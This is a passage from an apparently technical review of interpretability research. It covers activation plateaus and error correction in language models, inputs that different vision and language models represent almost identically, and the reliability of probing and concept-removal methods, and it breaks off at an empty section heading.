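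Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found a similar pattern in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with seven or eight billion parameters. They rotated activations through a full circle, passed them through a few layers, and measured how much the output changed per degree. The output changed slowly near a real activation and fastest about 90 degrees away in either direction. When the circle passed through two real activations, the output changed slowly near each and quickly between them.

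Artificial vectors with matching statistics also lay in a slow zone, but two of them usually shared the same zone. This complicates the contrast Heimersheim and Mendel drew, since artificial starting points in their experiment had no plateau. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because they used different models, different layers and a different number of layers between patching and measurement. A more important limit for the question of nearby inputs is that Finlayson and colleagues paired activations at random. They expect a more complex picture for very similar activations, such as those of the same token in slightly different contexts.

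The slow zones correspond to differences in behaviour. Along the direction from English to Chinese, Llama predicts English tokens in one zone and Chinese tokens in another. Finlayson and colleagues used this to steer the model, choosing the strength separately for each activation so that the steered activation landed at the slowest point of the Chinese zone. This worked only slightly better than using the best fixed strength. On general web text, Chinese tokens made up 77.9% of the model's top predictions, compared with 74.8% at the best fixed strength, and on Wikipedia text the gain was one percentage point.

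It is less clear whether later layers bring a displaced state back to where it would have been. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) found that residual-stream states tended to return to the average path after being moved to other points in a compressed space, most reliably when they were moved in the middle layers. *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics* (2026), however, examined 111 candidate resting points for the flow from layer to layer in four GPT-2 and Pythia models and found that only nine attracted states from all sides. Eleven repelled them, and 91 were saddles, which draw states in along some directions and push them away along others.

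Both analyses look at a few dimensions of a very large space. A plateau can also occur without a true resting point, if the directions in which a displaced state still differs have little effect on the output. The term "attracting basin" may suggest a stronger kind of correction than the experiments have established.

### The error-correction hypothesis

Heimersheim and Mendel looked for plateaus because of a theory about how networks store information. Many researchers think that models represent features, such as "this text is in French", as directions in activation space, and that they represent more features than the space has dimensions, which is called superposition. The directions can't all be at right angles, so each active feature slightly changes the values that later layers get for other features. These unwanted changes are called interference.

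Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied networks that compute new features from such noisy values. If every layer does this, the errors can grow exponentially with depth, so they placed a correction layer after each computing layer. They proved that such a network can carry out long computations on almost all inputs with few active features. The correction can be as simple as a threshold. If an absent feature has the value 0.1 and a present one 0.9, units that respond only above a certain level can restore these to nearly 0 and 1.

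A real language model that corrects errors in this way should have plateaus, and they should be shorter in the directions of features than in random directions. Most features are inactive at any moment, and a random move adds a little to many of them. In GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 coordinates, a random move of length 1 typically has a component of about 0.04 along any one feature's direction, while a move of the same length straight along that direction has a component of 1. The random move therefore has to be much longer before any single feature crosses its threshold. Hänni and colleagues call the plateaus in GPT-2 only "weak evidence" for error correction, so comparing plateau lengths in the two kinds of direction is an important test of the hypothesis.

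### Which directions break a plateau first

Because the true feature directions of a language model are unknown, Heimersheim and Mendel first used a substitute, the direction from one real activation toward another. The output changed after smaller moves in these directions than in random ones, as the hypothesis implies. Two months later, in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found a flaw in the comparison. Moving toward another activation also subtracts part of the original one, which has a large effect of its own. Once they removed this effect, the difference between real and random directions almost disappeared. Heimersheim then added a note to the original post saying he was less confident in the result about sensitive directions and that this flaw might explain most of it. This doubt does not extend to the plateaus.

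Later work used contrastive directions. A contrastive direction is the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of prompts that match except for one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". In *Finding features in transformers* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested contrastive directions for language, programming language and gender in three model families. Rotations toward these directions ended the plateau at much smaller angles than rotations toward random directions. In Qwen3-1.7B, rotating about 20 degrees from English toward Mandarin made around 80% of the output tokens Mandarin.

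Two vectors 20 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of 0.94, which looks very close. In GPT-2, random rotations of 40 degrees had barely any effect. But the difference between two real inputs is not random, and when it consists mainly of one concept, it may lie along the kind of direction to which the model is most sensitive. A plateau measured with random moves can therefore greatly overstate how far apart two real inputs can be and still be processed the same way.

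Sensitivity alone does not show that a model has separate thresholds for separate features. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested more specifically whether a model responds more to a single candidate feature than to a mixture of two. They rotated activations at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B and measured the change at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short prompts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this change exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the largest response along the less responsive direction.

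Suppose two directions on their own break the plateau at angles α₁ and α₂. A mixture contains them in proportions cos φ and sin φ, so φ = 45° is an even mixture. The researchers measured the breaking angle α for many mixtures and chose the exponent p that best fits

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1.

When each axis is scaled by its own breaking angle, these points form a superellipse. At p = 2 the curve is a circle, so only the overall size of the move matters, and a mixture breaks the plateau as easily as a pure direction. As p grows, the curve approaches a square. In that limit, each direction has its own threshold, and a mixture has no effect until one of its two parts crosses its threshold.

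For an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the formula gives sin α = 2^(1/2 − 1/p) · sin α₁. The following results assume that each direction alone breaks the plateau at 20 degrees.

| p | Breaking angle of an even mixture | Increase in sin α |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.0° | none |
| 2.3 | 21.0° | 5% |
| 3 | 22.6° | 12% |
| no limit | 28.9° | 41% |

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built 33 contrastive directions, 14 for concepts such as wealth and tense, ten for natural languages and nine for programming languages. They kept the 318 pairs whose directions overlapped least. Their other candidate features were MELBO directions, found by searching for the moves that change later layers most, and SAE directions, taken from a sparse autoencoder (a model trained to rebuild activations as sums of a few learned directions). As controls, they used random directions, averaged differences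 between unrelated activations, and principal components (the directions in which activations vary most).

| Directions | Median p | Mean p (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.30 | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) |
| SAE | 2.19 | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) |
| MELBO | 2.16 | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) |
| Random | 2.02 | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) |
| Differences of unrelated activations | 2.02 | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) |
| Principal components | 1.97 | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) |

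Differences between unrelated activations are the most demanding control, because they resemble contrastive directions in everything except a shared concept. The result for contrastive directions also held in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B, and when the researchers changed the layers, the threshold, the source of the text or the measure of change. The median p stayed between 2.11 and 2.50 across these variations. When the researchers gradually turned 40 of the contrastive pairs toward random directions, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

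An exponent p of 2.3 is a small effect, since the state has to move only about 5% further along a mixture than along a pure direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that this value is an underestimate because contrastive directions only approximate the model's real features. They checked this on an artificial network that removes noise from its input and has 4 to 16 times as many features as neurons. Using the network's known feature directions, they found a p between 3 and 3.4. When they used directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones, p fell to between 2.3 and 2.6, close to the values in language models. The argument is plausible, but the artificial network has only two layers and an unusual activation function, so we can't use it to determine the true value in a language model.

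SAE directions have a p above 2 here, although in *Finding features in transformers* they broke the plateau no earlier than random directions in most cases. These results are consistent because the exponent p compares each pair of directions with its own mixtures, after scaling by the breaking angles. A pair can therefore have a high p even if neither direction is unusually sensitive.

Any quadratic response, including the Jacobian distance dᵀJᵀJd, has an exponent of 2. A quadratic response has at most as many independent axes as the space has dimensions, so if there are more features than dimensions, it cannot be stronger along every feature than in all the directions between them. For example, if a quadratic response is equally strong along three features spaced 60 degrees apart in a plane, it must be equally strong in every direction in that plane. A response with an exponent above 2 does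 not have this limit. An exponent above 2 also means that the Jacobian at a real activation, which describes only very small steps, does not capture the thresholds that determine where the plateau ends.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim hoped to discover features by searching for directions with a high p. In preliminary attempts, they found directions that did not otherwise behave like features. They now think p > 2 is necessary but not sufficient for a direction to be a feature.

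### What causes the plateaus

In a comment on Heimersheim and Mendel's post, Lawrence Chan, a co-author of the theory paper by Hänni and colleagues, argued that two ordinary facts would explain the results, with or without superposition. First, the model behaves correctly on text like its training data. Many slightly different inputs require the same answer, so a model that answers them correctly must be insensitive to the small differences between their activations. Chan's example is a test question preceded by different sets of worked examples. Training does not force the model to be equally stable around artificial activations. Second, the model represents information along particular directions. A random move in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to all of these directions, so it has little effect, while a move along one of them has a large effect.

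Heimersheim agreed that plateaus do not distinguish superposition from its absence. He replied that correct behaviour is a reason to expect insensitivity but does not explain how the network achieves it. The effect of the move might last through the final layer and be lost only in the conversion to probabilities. To check this, the researchers moved activations at the twelfth layer instead of the second, and the difference between real and random directions disappeared. The layers in between must therefore reduce the effect of the move, which he considered a kind of error correction, whatever its purpose. He allowed that the mechanism could be as general as units that need their input to pass a threshold.

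The two positions are largely compatible, because Chan's explains why training would favour plateaus and Heimersheim's concerns what happens inside the network. The experiments on GPT-2 Large support the idea that the layers actively reduce differences, since the plateaus depend on the feedforward blocks and grow with every layer. They don't show that the purpose of this reduction is to remove interference between features in superposition.

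The exponent p narrows the possible explanations further. Correct behaviour and linear features alone would not make a model respond less to a mixture than to its parts, so each feature seems to have something like its own threshold. But a network with fewer features than dimensions could also have such thresholds, and it would then give a p above 2 as well. The result is therefore what we would expect if models compute in superposition, but it does not prove that they do. A p of 2 for every kind of direction would have counted against the theory.

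Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim raise another possible explanation, which doesn't assume fixed feature directions. Real activations may lie on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space, and later layers may move activations that are slightly off this surface back onto it. Random moves would then have little effect because almost all of them lead off the surface. Later layers would not undo a move along the surface, from the state of one plausible text to that of another.

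## Different inputs that land on nearly the same representation

Perturbation experiments start from one activation and move it. Other experiments use feature collisions, which are pairs of clearly different inputs whose representations almost coincide at some layer. Much of the work on collisions uses image classifiers, where each layer usually passes its entire output to the next, so researchers can compare whole states and avoid the problems of comparing a single token position.

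When two inputs have close representations, people conclude that later layers process them alike and that they mean the same thing to a person. Explanations by example need both conclusions to be true, because a user who sees an input's nearest neighbours assumes that the network treats them like the input because of a resemblance the user can see. The first conclusion can be true when the second is false. If a network gave a picture of a car almost the same representation as a picture of a dog and then labelled both "dog", the later layers would have processed the pictures alike even though they don't resemble each other to a person.

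### Collisions built on purpose

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, showed how to construct such pairs. They took a source image and an unrelated guide image, and searched for a barely visible change to the source that would give it the guide's representation:

I* = arg min ‖φₖ(I) − φₖ(I_guide)‖², subject to ‖I − I_source‖∞ < δ.

Here φₖ(I) is the representation of image I at layer k. The search finds the image whose representation is closest to the guide's, among all images whose pixel values each differ from the source's by less than δ. Sabour and colleagues usually set δ to 10 on a scale of 0 to 255.

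Most of the searches on the classifier Caffenet targeted FC7, the last layer before the class scores. On average, they reduced the distance between the source's and guide's representations at that layer by 88%. In 71% of test pairs, the altered image had the same three nearest neighbours as the guide. An explanation based on nearest neighbours at this layer could therefore show three dogs as the closest matches to a picture that people would see as a car.

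Caffenet gave the altered image the guide's label in 95% of 100 random pairs and never gave it the source's label. In the other 5%, the label matched neither image, so a small remaining distance was sometimes enough to change the result. Other networks gave the guide's label in 97% to 100% of cases. Only one layer follows FC7, so this is a limited test of how later layers process nearby representations.

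Nearly matching the guide's representation was harder in early layers. With the same limit on pixel changes, the search removed only about a third of the distance at Caffenet's second convolutional layer. When Sabour and colleagues reconstructed images from the internal states, those from lower layers still resembled the source, and the resemblance to the guide began at the targeted layer. The network therefore processes the altered image and its guide differently before that layer and similarly only after it.

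The Jacobian at the source image, which describes the effect of very small changes, would not have revealed these collisions. When the researchers replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source, the search could remove no more than about 20% of the distance. Networks with random weights had similar collisions, so training doesn't seem to be the main cause. Part of the reason may be that Caffenet reduces 154,587 input values to 4,096 at FC7, so a great many images must have nearly the same representation.

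### What robust training changed

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, repeated the exercise in ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, without limiting the size of the pixel changes. They adjusted one photograph until its vector in the second-to-last layer nearly matched that of an unrelated photograph. In a normally trained network, the adjusted photograph still tended to look almost exactly like the original.

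Only a linear classifier follows this layer, so if the two images' vectors are a distance r apart, the gap between the scores of classes i and j differs between the images by at most ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖r, where wᵢ and wⱼ are the weights for those classes. Nearly equal vectors therefore get nearly equal scores, and the labels can differ only if two classes are almost tied.

The results changed when Engstrom and colleagues trained the network adversarially, on the small image changes that increase its error the most. Matching a photograph's vector now produced an image that resembled the photograph, whatever the starting image, even when the photograph showed something outside the training classes. Matching the vector now also required pixel changes much larger than those the network had learned to resist, so the effect was not just local stability around each training image.

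Adversarial training thus made close representations a better sign that two inputs look alike to people. It did not change the argument about the linear classifier, which applies equally to both networks. A training method can therefore improve how well close representations predict human judgments of similarity without affecting how well they predict similar processing by later layers.

### Identical scores for unrelated images

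An image classifier can also keep all the information about an image and still give unrelated images the same output. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built a network that is a bijection, meaning that every image has its own final state and running the network backwards recovers the image exactly. A few coordinates of that state are the class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest. The network's top choice was wrong on 29.5% of test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, only slightly more than the 28.7% for the established network VGG-19.

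The researchers joined the scores from one image to the ignored coordinates from another and ran the network backwards. The new image looked like the second one but had exactly the same 1,000 class scores as the first. They also used a search like that of Sabour and colleagues to find unrelated images with nearly identical scores in ResNet-152, an ordinary classifier.

The later processing is the same here by construction, because the researchers fixed the scores in advance. They found instead that images with the same scores can look to people like almost anything. The result also depends on which coordinates one compares. The new image shares its scores with the first image and all its other coordinates with the second, so it could easily be closer to the second when distance is measured over the full state, even though its output matches the first.

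In a simpler test, a network had to tell whether a point in 100 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 10. It reached 100% accuracy, yet Jacobsen and colleagues could move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing its prediction. A second classifier, trained on the coordinates that the original classifier ignored, did not make this mistake, so the representation did contain the needed information.

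They attribute this to cross-entropy, the standard training objective, which rewards scores that predict the label but doesn't push the network to use every feature relevant to the label. If one cue is enough on the training data, the network can ignore the rest. They propose adding the second classifier to the training and penalising the network whenever that classifier can predict the label from the ignored coordinates.

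### Model metamers

Vision scientists call two physically different stimuli metamers if they produce the same response in the visual system and so look the same. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made the equivalent for artificial networks. They started from random noise and adjusted it over 24,000 steps to reduce

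‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖,

where A is the activation of a natural image or sound at one stage of the network and A′ is that of the metamer. Unlike Sabour and colleagues, they did not try to make the input resemble anything else, so the result shows what the network leaves undetermined.

They matched the network's whole state at a given stage. In networks with residual connections, they used only stages where all branches meet. A connection that skips a block carries information around it, so if they had matched only the block's output, the rest of the state could still have differed. When the match was close, all later stages matched too, while earlier stages generally did not.

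Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if it matched the original better than chance on three measures, judged against a million random pairs, and if the network gave both the same label. Requiring the same label guaranteed some of the agreement in labels, but they report that very few metamers that were close enough failed this requirement. This is good evidence that later layers treat very close whole states alike, and it covers many stages, whereas the tests at FC7 covered one.

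Human volunteers sorted the images into 16 categories, such as bear, chair and truck. They did well on metamers from early stages, but their accuracy was near chance on those from the latest stages in all ten standard networks, and many of these late-stage images looked like noise. The pattern was the same for metamers of spoken words from two speech-recognition networks. Late-stage metamers were still hard to recognise when networks were trained without labels. Adversarial training made them easier to recognise, but they remained harder than natural images.

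Other networks also usually failed to recognise the late-stage metamers of a standard ResNet-50. Each network seems to discard some differences between inputs that its task does not require it to discard. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this explanation with images matched to several networks at once, which can look natural and recognisable even when the match is at a late layer. A small distance between two inputs' representations in one network is therefore weaker evidence of shared meaning than a small distance in several separately trained networks.

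### Photographs that CLIP encodes almost alike

All these collisions involve inputs that someone constructed. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) noted that earlier attacks needed noise that is very unlikely to occur in a natural image. Collisions between ordinary photographs are therefore more relevant to everyday use.

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) found pairs of different images that have nearly the same representation in CLIP, a model with one encoder for images and one for text. CLIP is trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. Many systems that answer questions about images pass the output of CLIP's image encoder to a language model. The researchers searched existing image collections for what they call CLIP-blind pairs, which have a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder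 trained only on images.

Each of 150 image pairs had questions about the visible difference between the two images, such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model earned credit for a pair only if it answered correctly for both images, so random guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. Of the models tested, all from 2023, only GPT-4V and Gemini scored above chance on pairs, and GPT-4V was more than 50 percentage points behind people.

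Tong and colleagues concluded that CLIP's encoder had failed to capture the details. In support, they found that two systems built on CLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, tended to fail on the same kinds of detail as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) used a similar search, with a looser threshold for CLIP and a stricter one for DINOv2, and recorded 204 errors by GPT-4V. But OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4V's image encoder, so those errors can't be attributed to CLIP representing different images almost identically.

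*On Erroneous Agreements of CLIP Image Embeddings* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) later showed that image embeddings with high cosine similarity can still preserve the difference between the images. It used pairs of photographs that differ only in how two objects are placed, for example a dog to the left or right of a table. It compared CLIP, which chooses the caption whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's, with LLaVA-1.5, which uses the same image encoder with unchanged weights. Guessing would again succeed on 25% of pairs.

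| Difference between the images | Average cosine in CLIP | Pairs CLIP got right | Pairs LLaVA-1.5 got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right, set A | 0.995 | 1.9% | 98.1% |
| On or under, set A | 0.971 | 23.3% | 60.2% |
| Left or right, set B | 0.955 | 10.8% | 100% |
| In front or behind, set B | 0.902 | 7.8% | 97.1% |

CLIP's scores in the top row are so far below chance because it treated the two images alike. Let v₁ and v₂ be the image vectors and t₁ and t₂ the caption vectors, all scaled to length 1. CLIP gets both images right only if

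v₁ · (t₁ − t₂) > 0 > v₂ · (t₁ − t₂).

If v₁ and v₂ are almost equal, the two products usually have the same sign, so CLIP picks the same caption for both images and gets one of them wrong. CLIP was right on 49.0% of single images but only 1.9% of pairs, which implies that it chose the same caption twice in about 94% of pairs. LLaVA-1.5 did so in about 2% of pairs.

Li and colleagues use the vectors (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) to illustrate how a later layer can treat nearby representations differently. The vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.989, but a layer that subtracts the first entry from the third gets 2 for one and −2 for the other. Closeness also failed to predict which pairs LLaVA-1.5 would get wrong. The model did worst on the "on or under" pairs, although the "left or right" pairs in the same set were closer together.

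The contrast also arises because the two systems use different parts of CLIP's state. The cosine similarity compares one summary vector per image, while LLaVA-1.5 receives a separate vector for each patch. Li and colleagues argue that these patch vectors and their positions preserve the detail. So the experiment does not show that LLaVA-1.5 recovered the difference from two nearly identical summary vectors. As with the Colosseum and Louvre prompts, two inputs can be close in the part of the state that a researcher compares and still differ in the rest.

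The outcome also depends on what else the later layers receive. Li and colleagues converted LLaVA-1.5 into a system that, like CLIP, turns each image into one vector and compares it with captions. The system got 95.1% of the left-or-right pairs in set A right when the prompt included the question about the objects, and none right when it didn't. The image encoder and the photographs were the same in both cases, so whether the same two image states led to different choices depended on the prompt.

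On the CLIP-blind pairs, LLaVA-1.5 did little better than chance, with 25.3% of pairs and 61.7% of single questions correct. It was therefore right about one image and wrong about the other in about 73% of pairs, as expected if it gives both images the same answer. But when Li and colleagues compared the model's outputs for the two images directly, accuracy rose to 23.3 percentage points above chance, because small differences between the outputs often favored the correct answers. The later layers thus treated many of these pairs alike if one compares only the answers, even though the output probabilities differed.

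A high cosine similarity between two image vectors is a poor test of what an encoder has lost. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* similarly finds that the distribution of cosine similarities across a collection of images does not reliably show whether CLIP arranges images badly.

### Long prompts that converge at the last token

Language models can give nearly the same representation to different prompts of ordinary text if the prompts are long and repetitive. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compared pairs of prompts that are identical except that one repeats the final token once more. They proved that the two last-token vectors in the final layer become arbitrarily close as the prompts get longer, which they call representational collapse. The proof assumes that token vectors stay bounded and that the effect of position fades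 with distance.

Different inputs can land on nearly the same representation because attention weights add up to 1. If the attention scores are bounded, each token's weight shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n as the number of tokens n grows, so one extra token in a long input has very little effect on the result.

An attention head that weights all tokens equally and averages their values outputs k/(k + 1) for a prompt of one 0 followed by k ones. Many language models store activations in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can represent numbers between 0.5 and 1 only in steps of 1/256.

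| Ones in the two prompts | Exact averages | Averages in bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 0.8333 and 0.8571 | 0.8320 and 0.8555 |
| 10 and 11 | 0.9091 and 0.9167 | 0.9102 and 0.9180 |
| 20 and 21 | 0.9524 and 0.9545 | 0.9531 and 0.9531 |
| 100 and 101 | 0.9901 and 0.9902 | 0.9883 and 0.9883 |

With 20 and 21 ones, or with 100 and 101, this head gives the same number for both prompts. Some pairs of longer prompts, such as those with 101 and 102 ones, still get different numbers, but every average rounds to 1 once a prompt has at least 511 ones. A real model has many heads with uneven weights and also uses information about position, so it can keep the prompts apart for longer. But Barbero and colleagues observed the same convergence in Gemma 7B and linked it to errors language models make when counting or copying items in long sequences. Adding commas between groups of repeated digits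 helped keep the vectors apart.

Once rounding has made the two prompts' last-token vectors identical in the final layer, the model must give both prompts the same next-token probabilities, because the prediction depends only on that vector. If the prompts contain different numbers of ones and the question is how many there are, the model can't answer both correctly.

### Why different prompts still have different states

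This is compatible with the theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues that a standard transformer is almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts never share a last-token state. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic and sets no minimum distance between states. In the table, the exact average k/(k + 1) is different for every k, so the toy head is injective on these prompts, but consecutive averages get arbitrarily close as k grows.

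When a model's internal numbers are rounded to finite precision, some different prompts must produce exactly the same state. The last-token state of Llama-3.1-8B consists of 4,096 numbers, so at 16 bits each it can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ values. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, or about 17 bits per token, so there are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible states. Nikolaou and colleagues found no identical states among five billion pairs of prompts, but that is a tiny fraction of all pairs, and most possible prompts are meaningless strings that no one would sample.

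Injectivity also doesn't determine how later layers treat two states. In an extreme example, the bijective classifier built by Jacobsen and colleagues never gives two images the same final state but can give completely different images exactly the same 1,000 scores.

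## Information a probe can read but later layers ignore

A state can hold information that has no effect on the output, as in the bijective classifier. Researchers usually use a probe, a small classifier, to check whether a state contains information about a property.

To train a probe, a researcher runs many inputs through the network, saves the vector h at one layer for each, and labels each vector with the property, such as whether the sentence is in the past tense. The network's own weights stay fixed. The simplest probe is linear and computes

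p = σ(w · h + b),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and p is the estimated probability of past tense. Training adjusts w and b to fit the labels, and the researcher then measures accuracy on new inputs. High accuracy shows that this kind of probe can decode the property at that layer. But w comes from the probe's training, not from the network, and the later layers may respond to quite different directions.

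In the earlier example with states A = (10, 0.1), B = (10, −0.1) and C = (5, 0.1), only the second coordinate affects the output. A probe that checks whether the first coordinate is above 7.5 can mislead in two ways. It separates A from C perfectly, although both lead to an output of 10, and it puts A and B in one class, although their outputs are 10 and −10.

### Probes that memorise

A probe can also reach high accuracy through its own ability to learn. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on ELMo, an early language model. Their probes assigned one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word. They also built a control task by giving every word a random tag that stayed the same in all sentences. A probe can learn this task only by memorising which tag belongs to which word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy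 on the random ones.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes perform equally well on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise almost any labelling. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make the word easier to identify.

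*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible solution is pure memorisation. Low selectivity therefore shows only that a probe could have memorised the real tags.

Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to whatever shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict which states from a chain of reasoning would lead to success when patched into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. When the experimenters shuffled the labels among states at the same position, all 50 probes did worse than with the real labels. A result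 like this makes it more likely that the probe reads the intended property, but it can't show whether the network uses that property.

### Properties the task never needed

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. One training set contained only pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so tense could not help the networks choose an answer. For comparison, the researchers trained the same networks on an equal number of ordinary pairs.

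They then probed both sets of networks for tense, using sentences in which it varied. In one network, the probe was 82.8% accurate after past-tense training and 82.9% accurate after ordinary training, where guessing would give 50%. The results for singular and plural subjects and objects were similar. Much of the information came from word embeddings already trained on another task. When the networks started with random embeddings, accuracy on tense fell to about 63%, but still hardly depended on the training set.

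A synthetic task gave the same result with random noise. The network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" at a random later position in half of the strings. A probe could detect the irrelevant "c" well above chance. Probes did worse on networks with smaller states, which suggests that a network with spare capacity keeps information the task doesn't require.

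### Removing a property to see whether it matters

A more direct test is to remove the property from the state and see whether the network's behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with the language model BERT. They trained a linear probe and removed the direction it had found. For a single direction w of length 1, the new state is

h′ = h − (h · w)w.

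They then trained another probe on the new states, removed its direction too, and repeated this until a linear probe could do no better than always guessing the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

BERT's word-prediction layer received the altered final-layer vectors. The input to BERT included the word it had to predict, so its accuracy was about 94% before any removal.

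| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity type | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
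| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probe could read where phrases start and end, but removing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Across the six properties, the correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was close to zero, though six is a small sample. But when the experimenters hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries did lower accuracy, by 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in an earlier layer and no longer need them at the end.

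### Does removal damage other information?

The results for grammatical role are harder to interpret. To erase it, INLP removed 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors, and removing 738 random directions did almost as much harm. Elazar and colleagues also gave the correct labels back to the network and retrained its final step. Accuracy returned to at least 92% for the other properties but only to 73.8% for grammatical role, so the procedure must have removed more than grammatical role.

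Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe may rely partly on a correlated feature even under ideal conditions, when the intended feature is enough for perfect accuracy. Suppose a state has two numbers. The first carries the property a researcher wants to remove, and later layers use only the second. The examples with the property are (1, 1) and (3, −1), and those without it are (−1, −1) and (−3, 1).

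The sign of the first number separates the two groups perfectly. But many probes are trained to find the boundary with the largest margin, which is the distance to the nearest example. Using only the first number gives a margin of 1, while weighting both equally gives 1.41, so the probe's direction is (1, 1). Removing that direction turns the state (1, 1) into (0, 0), which also erases the second number, the one the later layers use. Their output changes, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the later layers used the first number. Kumar and colleagues also proved that repeated removal can eventually destroy all the information in the state.

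To remove information more precisely, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the BERT tests with two newer methods. For each label, mean projection removes the direction from the average of all other states to the average of the states with that label. LEACE provably removes everything a linear probe could use. For grammatical role, both methods removed only 41 directions.

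| Method | Word accuracy without grammatical role | After random removal |
|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| LEACE | 86.8% | 93.7% |

With INLP, random removal hurt performance more than removing grammatical role did, so the test gave no evidence that BERT used grammatical role. The newer methods show that BERT does use it, but with them removal lowers performance by 7 to 15 percentage points, while the original experiment suggested a drop of 87. The objection therefore applies strongly to INLP but much less to removing properties in general.

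Another reply is to change the property instead of erasing it, for example by editing a singular subject's state so that it encodes a plural. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared both approaches on BERT's choice between verb forms such as "lock" and "locks". They used separately trained probes to measure how completely each edit changed the intended property and how little it affected another. Every method involved a tradeoff between these goals, and none was reliable at all layers, but changing the property was more reliable than erasing it. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applied these measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and reports a newer editing method that changes the intended property completely. But the measures rely on probes, so they could miss side effects that no one has trained a probe to detect.

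Removing too little causes the opposite mistake, in which a property looks unused even though the network depends on it. If a state stores a property twice, as in (z, z), and a researcher erases only the first copy, later layers can still use the second, so the output may stay the same. *Refit the Probe* (2026) therefore argues that removing a single direction doesn't test whether a property is necessary. Training a new probe after each removal, as INLP does, at least shows whether another linear copy remains.

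### Important features that take up little of the distance

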